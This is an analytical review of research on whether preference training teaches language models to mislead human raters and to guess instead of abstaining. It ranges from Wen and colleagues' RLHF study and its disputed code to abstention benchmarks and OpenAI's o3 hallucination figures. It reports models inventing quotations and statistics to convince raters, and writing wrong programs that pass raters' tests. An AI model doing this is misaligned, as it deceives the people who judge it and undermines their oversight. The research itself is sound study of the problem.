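Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to find out what had persuaded them. The model invented evidence both before and after preference training, but the later inventions looked more relevant. One question asked what would happen if the money for academic publishing went to open-access journals, and both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more funds. The earlier version gave a general argument, while the later one gave what looked like a quotation from the passage, with many figures for gains to the British and American economies. The figures had no bearing on publishers' income, but the rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

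Preference training also made arguments more consistent. The earlier version sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. The later arguments stuck to one answer, and their reasoning errors were subtler.

The training changed wrong programs in a similar way. Before it, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the rater accepted the later program, which passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but not the earlier one, which passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up following the code and relied on their tests. And they contained fewer of the mistakes raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

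The team tested whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible by training the models again with a reward for actual correctness and having raters judge answers to 160 of the questions. This time the models got more answers right. Raters' approval rose only slightly or fell, and their acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the passage task, the arguments were often unconvincing, so raters tended to answer "unsure". In programming, raters' confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence that the reward was the cause.

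An automatic detector did no better than the raters. Earlier researchers had built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model they had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues adapted the probe to their own programming model, it did little better than chance.

### The dispute over the code

Wen and colleagues described their method as standard, which would make any misleading behaviour an unintended result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they re-ran the experiment, planning to build on it, their trained models each settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it in about 98% of answers. The model that Wen's team had released from before preference training already chose B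 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the inputs. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% didn't contain enough to answer the questions. The reward models received no passage. They scored an answer and its argument from only the question and the two options, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the passage.

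If the chatbot usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the chatbot can learn little except how to argue convincingly. Chandna and colleagues therefore group the experiment with earlier ones that set out to produce misleading models, a comparison Wen and colleagues had wanted to avoid. The original paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the chatbot's inputs, even though the chatbot received part of it, so a reader could hardly have spotted the problem there.

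Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, the passage task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They first ran the original code and reproduced its result, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave the full passage to both the chatbot and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the chatbot reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%.

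In one of their own checks, they restored the shortened passages and the reward model that could not see the passage, but kept the newer Llama and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They write that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern, but this check suggests that changing the model or instructions is enough to remove it, so the original result looks fragile. The arguments may still have become more persuasive, since that can happen while accuracy stays flat.

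Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters, so nobody knows how many of the repaired model's errors raters would catch. That model was wrong on 28% of questions. Suppose raters accepted 70% of these errors, as they did with the original model after training. Undetected errors would then come to about 20% of all questions, compared with about 24% before training, when 51% of answers were wrong and raters accepted 47% of those. So raters could accept a much larger share of the errors while fewer errors in total got past them.

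Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. A reward model without the passage imitates real raters with too little time to check a long text. They had neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They also argued that many companies with less computing power than the leading ones cut inputs short too.

The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, though a rater who skims a passage still knows more than one who has none. It is much weaker about the chatbot, because withholding most of the passage from the model that must answer doesn't imitate any weakness of raters, and a developer who wanted correct answers wouldn't do it. The control run gives Wen and colleagues some support. If it used the same shortened passages, which seems likely, then short passages alone didn't make the answers so misleading, and the reward caused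 much of the difference.

The missing-passage problem does not affect the programming task. Chandna and colleagues found that the code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The length limit might have favoured dense code, which could account for some of the unreadable programs. It explains less well why wrong programs passed the raters' own tests, as one would expect if training rewarded passing easy tests. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the effect.

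They also agree that training on human approval clearly gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment reveals little about how often it happens in ordinary preference training, and that the reported effects are probably too large. That seems right for the passage task, where the results show what happens when a reward can't check correctness at all. The programming result stands, but it rests on ten raters and one small model.

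### Older models that stopped avoiding questions

A larger study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), compared whole families of models instead of following one training run. It covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve from the open BLOOM project. The questions asked the models to add numbers, solve anagrams, name cities, answer science questions and reformat information. The researchers put each question in 15 wordings and used a program to sort about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

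The larger and later models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and wrong answers made up much of the difference. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4 but fell less in the LLaMA family. Zhou and colleagues found that the rate at which models answered wrongly instead of abstaining rose strongly with size. Avoidance did not grow much as questions got harder, so the models rarely declined the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

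This shift from avoidance to wrong answers can happen without raters having any part in it. It does look like what raters would produce if they disliked "I don't know", and Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had been penalising answers that hedged. But their "avoidant" category includes output that isn't an answer at all, such as a rambling continuation of the question, as well as abstentions. Models without post-training produce a lot of that output, and teaching them to answer removes it. The same trend also appeared in the post-trained BLOOM models, which had learned from examples of many tasks, with no human preference data.

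Zhou and colleagues also ran a survey in which people, mostly non-experts, judged models' responses and could say that they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, they typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong ones. That detection rate of at least 60% is better than most of Wen's measurements, but the tasks differed from Wen's and some were easy to check. For example, anyone can verify an anagram by counting letters. Acceptance of wrong answers was reliably low only for anagrams and easy sums. On hard questions, people often recognised the difficulty and accepted the wrong answer anyway.

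Showing a trend in rater exploitation would require knowing how often people accept each model's wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues report acceptance by question difficulty instead, so their paper shows that people miss many errors but not that they miss more errors from GPT-4 than from GPT-3. A press release, Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, adds that the newer o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had trouble with abstention and with easy questions. The evidence for this is a collection of examples that Zhou and colleagues call anecdotal, and it doesn't measure what people accepted.

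### Confident wording and slower judges

If people take confidence for accuracy, preference training could lower the share of errors they catch just by changing a model's tone. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2023) on the appeal of an assertive tone. According to Ashbach's *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability* (2025), a later experiment found that people misjudge how reliable chatbot answers are, but distinguish right answers from wrong ones better when the wording reflects the model's actual confidence. People lose that clue when a model sounds equally sure of everything.

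*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how preference training affects misleading language. After this training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction score of 5 from the evaluator, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, as they would if the model were exploiting its raters. But satisfaction scores don't show whether anyone believed a false claim, so they can't replace a measure of how often people catch errors.

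Other research bears on whether slower, more careful judges would do better. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, after telling them it was usually but not always correct. In one experiment, participants could check the model's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers after checking, including the wrong ones. Half of them also had GPT-4's guidance on how to research its claims, and their confidence in wrong answers rose too.

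In the other experiment, 192 people recruited online discussed difficult two-answer questions with GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. Some first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Accuracy on those questions is a better measure of error detection than overall accuracy, because a person who always agreed with GPT-4 would be right 75% of the time without catching any errors.

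These experiments weaken the idea that people miss errors only because they have too little time. They don't isolate the effect of preference training, though, because Recchia and colleagues tested a single finished model. People may have trusted its wrong answers because training had made those answers persuasive, or because they knew the model was usually right and lacked expertise themselves.

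### Detection as models improve

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that people's knowledge of things the model didn't know had probably contributed to that advantage. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation past one exchange were less likely to get the right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gains on these questions may have come from people answering from their own knowledge where possible and otherwise accepting the model's answer. Raters who use this strategy catch fewer errors as models' knowledge surpasses theirs, even if training never rewards a persuasive mistake.

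A review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. People and an AI system working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the system, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. Most current leading models are better than a typical rater at the kinds of factual question that benchmarks use, so a human check probably adds less on those questions than it once did.

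Some experiments have compared persuaders of different strength. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with an incentive to succeed tried to influence people's answers on a quiz. Deceptive persuasion lowered quiz takers' scores and truthful persuasion raised them, and the effects were somewhat larger with Claude.

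In both cases the researchers had assigned the model a side to argue. The results show that a capable model can make wrong answers harder to catch if it has a reason to, but not whether preference training gives current models such a reason. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that plausible citations and confident errors slip past users, but gave no figure for how often.

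None of these studies compares how well people catch the errors of two successive frontier models, the most capable of their time. Wen and colleagues compared two stages of a small model, Recchia and colleagues used one version of GPT-4, and Zhou and colleagues had successive models but did not separate the raters' mistakes by model. A direct test could copy Wen's design. Raters who don't know which model wrote which answer would judge the older and newer models' answers to questions that both got wrong, with the same time limit for each answer. Developers could run this test because they already employ raters and have their own earlier models.

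## Experiments on how training changes guessing and abstention

To find out which stage of training makes a model guess, researchers can train one model in several ways, or test the versions saved between stages, and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions each time. Most of these experiments use small open models and automatic graders, so they are better evidence about guessing than about whether models learn to fool raters.

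### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

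OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely in the pretrained model and much less closely after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general effect of instruction tuning and RLHF that occurs even when accuracy improves. It attributes this to developers optimising what they measure and rarely measuring calibration. The chat format also contributes, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

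*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model: the pretrained one, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. Only the last was badly miscalibrated, probably because of its training objective. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning score a model on the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, so it does best by giving accurate probabilities. Preference optimisation only trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

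A model can lose calibration and still make fewer errors. Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model gives A in 60% of its responses and B in 40%, so it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If training rewards right answers, the model learns to give A every time and is right 60% of the time. Its error rate falls from 48% to 40%, but because it now gives A with near-certainty, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grows from zero to about 40 points.

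After the change, however, asking the model the same question several times no longer reveals that it is unsure, because it gives the same answer each time. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Before further training, taking a majority vote over more sampled responses lowered the error rate and raised abstentions. After training for accuracy alone, the model almost never abstained, and voting helped little or made the error rate higher than the original model's.

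Models can also be underconfident. The Mistral researchers found that pretrained models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. Reinforcement learning sometimes improves calibration. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that the confidence models state in words became less accurate on factual questions after supervised training on reasoning examples, but more accurate in models such as DeepSeek-R1 that had gone through reinforcement learning. The same open reasoning models attempted many more questions than ordinary chat models, so better stated confidence did not lead them to abstain more.

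### What training with an automatic grader does to abstention

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran a fairly direct test of the guessing argument in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but a right answer earned 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer.

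Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. Refusals fell in all four models, and after training none declined more than 16% of any of the three unanswerable test sets. One test problem gives the average of a row of consecutive whole numbers after one is erased. It leaves out the original problem's statement that the row starts at 1, and without that detail no one can work out which number was erased. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

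A simple rule graded these answers by comparing the final answer with the key, and no rater was involved. The drop in refusals is therefore an effect of the scoring. Every training problem also had an answer, so the rule never rewarded "I don't know".

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares training with automatic graders to the stages before it. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, because they lack a key detail, contain a false premise or have no known answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog without stating its weight. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The researchers tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each training stage. On most kinds of question, abstention improved through supervised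 fine-tuning and then preference training, but fell after training with automatic graders.

Tülu 3 abstained more after preference training, except on questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. If preference training had taught the model that raters dislike "I don't know", abstention should have fallen in that stage. This counts against the idea that preference training always discourages abstention. It is weaker evidence about the effect of human raters, because a preference stage may use few human judgements, as in OLMo 3.

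These models seem to recognize, at least partly, when a question is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. One would expect this if training rewards only a final answer.

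*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) gives another reason why all-or-nothing rewards can leave confident errors in place. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each response changes the model in proportion to its reward, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero changes nothing. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time never produces the right one, so it gets no signal to move away from its error. Earlier in training, when the model is right perhaps once in a hundred attempts, 99 attempts change nothing and the hundredth causes a large change, which makes training unstable.

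### Full and partial training pipelines

Developers usually build reasoning models by fine-tuning a model on examples of long chains of thought, then applying reinforcement learning with automatic graders. Some skip one of these steps to save money or to study the other. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions.

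| Reasoning training | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline tends to reduce hallucination and the partial ones increase it. Expected calibration error followed the same pattern in the models they checked. It fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model trained with the full pipeline and rose by 0.042 to 0.156 in one trained with only reinforcement learning.

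However, they measured accuracy, which can fall without an increase in false statements. They didn't count abstentions separately, and some responses contained no answer at all. DeepMath-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, sometimes repeated one line of thought until it ran out of space, producing a response that a user would probably call useless rather than false. Looping or repeated flawed reasoning appeared in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA responses, compared with 5.6% for a model trained with the full pipeline.

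The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the pipeline, because Yao and colleagues used released models from different companies instead of training their own, as they acknowledge. They compared one of the four models with the full pipeline, Qwen3-32B, to the same model with reasoning switched off, which tests the effect of reasoning while answering, not of training. Their evidence from the models' internal activity is even weaker. They trained a probe to predict from this activity whether a model's answer would be right, but nine of the ten figures they report for it are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracy scores, which suggests a mistake in the table.

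Yao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from (28.5% to 23.8%). But when Li and Ng gave the same two models three other tests, R1 did worse on all of them. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, truthful answers fell from 53.0% with V3 to 45.2% with R1. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick the correct one of two answers, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 51.8%.

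Part of the disagreement may come from what the tests reward. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly test recall, and a longer chain of thought can help a model retrieve a fact. TruthfulQA counts a noncommittal answer as truthful, so a model that recalls more but abstains less could improve on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and get worse on TruthfulQA. Abstention can't explain the HaluEval results, because the model has to choose an answer there. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and attributed most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps.

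Some of their other figures are hard to interpret. For example, a small model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score 50%, so the score probably counts responses with no usable choice as wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the effect of the full pipeline as unsettled, which seems right. The evidence that reinforcement learning reduces abstention is more consistent than the evidence about its effect on accuracy.

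### Being a reasoning model and reasoning for longer

A reasoning model's errors may depend more on its training than on how long it thinks about a given question, though people often blame its long chain of thought. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from, and then varying how long one reasoning model can think.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects their reasoning training covered. Both had learned by imitating written chains of thought, not by reinforcement learning against a grader. Imitating examples in which the reasoning always reaches an answer can therefore teach a model to always answer.

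They then varied the length of the chain of thought in one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer chains of thought raised its accuracy, while its abstention on unanswerable questions stayed flat on one test and fell on another. Changing the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on more than 60,000 concepts that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They recombined parts of real names and discarded any combination that appeared in a huge collection of text. Any explanation of such a concept is a hallucination, so the error rate is the share of responses that aren't abstentions. Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones. When asked what an invented term meant, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gave an explanation 67% of the time, compared with 26% for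 Llama 3.1 8B. But they didn't test the ordinary versions of the same reasoning models, and an ordinary model, Gemma 3 12B, had the highest rate on that question, at 87%.

Their comparison of reasoning levels is better controlled because it uses one model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. Moving from low to medium reasoning cut its hallucination rate from 55% to 41% on questions about what an invented term meant, and from 73% to 44% on questions about where the term came from. These figures exclude responses that never reached a final answer, and such responses became common at the medium level. If the model failed to finish most often on questions it would have answered wrongly, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

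Abstentions can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained invented or incorrect information about something related.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, covered newer models and a wider range of reasoning levels. They asked about small simulated worlds where a program knows every right answer. In the grid world, a model reads a description of rooms and objects and answers questions such as which tiles will flood. In the terminal test, it reads a long record of computer commands and their output. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong at each level of reasoning:

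| | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | not tested |
| Grid world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Terminal, GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Terminal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 13.8% |

In the grid world, more reasoning barely changed error rates overall. The small rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate came mainly from questions that required predicting the result of an action, where errors rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the highest reasoning level. Reasoning clearly helped both models in the terminal test. The gain was much larger in chess, where GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 48.3% without reasoning to 0.3% with it, although the version without reasoning had only 256 tokens for its whole answer.

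Reasoning helped much less with abstention. The right response to about a fifth of the terminal questions was "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without reasoning and between 76.9% and 84.3% with it, depending on the reasoning level. All these tests supply the information the model needs, so they measure mistakes in reading and working things out, not whether a model that lacks a fact will make one up. Still, together with the s1.1 results, they suggest that longer reasoning mostly helps a model find answers that exist and does little to help it recognise when there is none.

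### Changing the reward

If scoring makes models guess, a different scoring rule should make them guess less. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested this with two rewards. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The second was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention. A language model compared each answer with the known correct one.

During training, the model produces several responses to each question, and each response becomes more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the group's average. Suppose a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers. Under the first reward, both score −1, so training favors neither. Under the second, abstentions score higher and become more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, an abstention can score below the average and become less likely. The second reward can therefore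 encourage abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourage it on those it can.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four tests of factual questions without any search results to help:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstention costs as much as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Abstention scores 0, error scores −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

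The last two rows differ only in the reward for abstaining. Making that reward neutral removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. If the two models otherwise had the same knowledge, only about 12% of the abstentions replaced a right answer, so the model had learned fairly well when to abstain.

Qwen2.5-7B lost more accuracy from the change in reward. Its error rate was 70.6% under the first reward and 12.9% under the second, but its accuracy was 28.6% under the first and 18.6% under the second. Before training, its accuracy was 22.7%. The tradeoff between errors and accuracy was better when the models received search results. Llama's error rate fell from 54.1% before training to 18.8% after it, and its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

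Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for an abstention, guessing pays on average only if the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The thresholds below follow from that formula, and the results are for Llama on one of the tests, with search results:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for guessing | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
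|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, and reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6. So roughly 63% of the suppressed answers would have been right, which is about what one would expect if the confidence needed to answer rose from 50% to 75%. Wei, Yang and colleagues call this excessive abstention. Whether it is excessive depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, and a doctor looking up a dose might well prefer the model trained with the +0.5 reward.

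R-Tuning, an earlier and cruder method, did make a model over-cautious. Researchers find the questions a model can't answer, relabel them with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on those labels. A Llama model solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems before it was trained this way on factual questions. Afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The model trained with the neutral reward for abstaining solved 84.6% of the same problems and abstained on 2.7%.

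Song and colleagues instead replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned the full point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8% after standard training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on ordinary school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. A smaller model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30%. With half the training problems unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 36% to 25%.

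Song and colleagues also report that the habit of declining unanswerable questions carried over from mathematics to general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", up from 9%. But their factual test contained no answerable questions, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100%. Another model had edited the training problems to make them unanswerable, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, about 13% of the edits had failed. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded refusals on problems that had an answer.

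Li and Ng rewarded factually supported sentences instead of abstentions. Their method splits a chain of thought into sentences, and a separate model compares each one with a passage from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. It also encourages supported sentences in responses that end in a wrong answer, and discourages contradicted ones in responses that end in a right answer. The model can therefore learn even when it never finds the right answer.

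After this training, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered truthfully 58.4% of the time on TruthfulQA, up from 38.2%, and its HaluEval accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its mathematics scores also improved greatly. The model scored lower on both HaluEval and mathematics when trained the same way without the fact checks. Li and Ng didn't report abstentions, so the gain could reflect better answers, more caution or both.

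### When the reward comes from preferences

In all these interventions, an automatic grader determined the reward, so a wrong answer gained nothing by sounding right unless the grader made a mistake. A change in the error rate therefore shows how the model responded to the scoring. When the reward comes from raters, or from a reward model trained to imitate them, a rise in errors could also mean that raters believed the wrong answers. Testing this requires measuring how often raters detect wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues did.

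Wei, Yang and colleagues included RLHF as a baseline. Without search results, Llama's abstentions rose from 14.8% to 21.5%, although one would expect them to fall if raters disliked "I don't know". Its error rate also rose, from 53.1% to 57.8%, and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. Qwen hardly changed. With search results, both models became slightly more accurate and made slightly fewer errors. In this experiment, preference training seems to have made Llama lose some right answers without making it guess more. RLHF was a small baseline in a study of something else, and nobody tested whether the wrong answers had become more convincing.

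## The 2025 reports that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than o1

Commercial developers keep most details of their training secret, so outsiders usually have to work from the test results developers publish. The best-known case involves two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. In OpenAI's own tests, both gave more wrong answers than o1, the reasoning model before them. This drew wide attention because OpenAI's earlier models had tended to hallucinate less with each generation.

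### The April 2025 figures

OpenAI (2025) published the results in the system card for the two models. The two tests were SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test made up of questions and publicly available facts about people. In his blog post *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details of it, so outsiders don't know how many questions it has, how obscure the people are, or how OpenAI grades an answer that is partly right.

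| | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

OpenAI published only the "correct" and "wrong" columns. The other two can be calculated from them if every remaining response was an abstention. SimpleQA works that way, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), written four months later for two other models, defines the hallucination rate on both tests as how often the model answers incorrectly. OpenAI also describes PersonQA as measuring "accuracy on attempted answers", but the published percentages can't cover only attempted answers, because each pair would then add up to 100%,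 and o1's add up to 63%.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

o3 was more accurate than o1 on both tests. On PersonQA it gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and abstained on 29 fewer. Which model did better depends on what a wrong answer costs. With an error penalty of L points, o3 scores higher only as long as

12 > 17 × L, or L < 0.71

The same calculation for SimpleQA, where o3 gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, puts the limit at about 0.29. Because OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentage points, the true limit could be from about 0.6 to 0.8 for PersonQA and about 0.1 to 0.5 for SimpleQA. Someone who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good should have preferred o1 on both tests.

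Wrong answers also made up a larger share of the answers o3 gave, 36% on PersonQA compared with 25% for o1. More guessing could explain this rise by itself. If o1 abstained mainly on the questions it was most likely to get wrong, a model with the same knowledge that attempted them would make more errors per answer. For example, if o3 had repeated o1's answers and then tried another 29 of every 100 questions, it would have got 12 of those 29 right, or 41%, compared with 75% of the questions o1 chose to answer.

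The figures are therefore compatible with a model that knows about as much as o1 and abstains less. Proving this would require comparing the models on the questions both attempted, and OpenAI didn't include that comparison in the card.

More guessing would also explain why the gap was much smaller on SimpleQA. o1 already answered 91% of those questions, so o3 could add few errors by guessing where o1 had abstained.

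### PersonQA scores that changed between reports

OpenAI's published PersonQA results sometimes differ between documents. The figures below come from the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), the card for the ordinary chat model GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025), and the *gpt-oss* card. The last column again assumes that the remaining responses are abstentions.

| PersonQA | Published | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
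|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| o1-mini | December 2024 | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Between December and April, o1's error rate on PersonQA fell from 20% to 16% and its accuracy from 55% to 47%. OpenAI noted in the April card that its figures for older models came from their latest versions and could differ slightly from launch figures. But o1's SimpleQA figures are the same in both cards, so PersonQA or its grading may have changed more than the model did.

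With the December figures as the baseline, o3 gave only 4 more right answers per 100 questions and 13 more wrong ones. Its error rate rose by about two thirds instead of doubling, but it gained so few right answers that the error penalty at which it stops being the better model falls from 0.71 to about 0.31.

o4-mini's results changed even more. Its PersonQA error rate was 48% in April and 36% in August, with the same accuracy, while its SimpleQA error rate moved only from 79% to 75%. OpenAI did not comment on the difference in the August card. A 12-point change with no new model is large next to the 17-point gap between o1 and o3, so a single PersonQA comparison deserves some caution.

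The GPT-4.5 card probably also contains a mistake. It lists GPT-4o at 28% right and 52% wrong, which are exactly the December figures for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* cites the same card for a GPT-4o error rate of 30%, so OpenAI may have published more than one version.

### How the press reported it

According to Techzine, TechCrunch was the first to report the PersonQA results. Other outlets followed within days, and most compared o3's 33% hallucination rate with o1's 16%. TechSpot said the rise reversed the trend that had defined recent AI progress, and noted that o3 also did worse than GPT-4o and the small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini.

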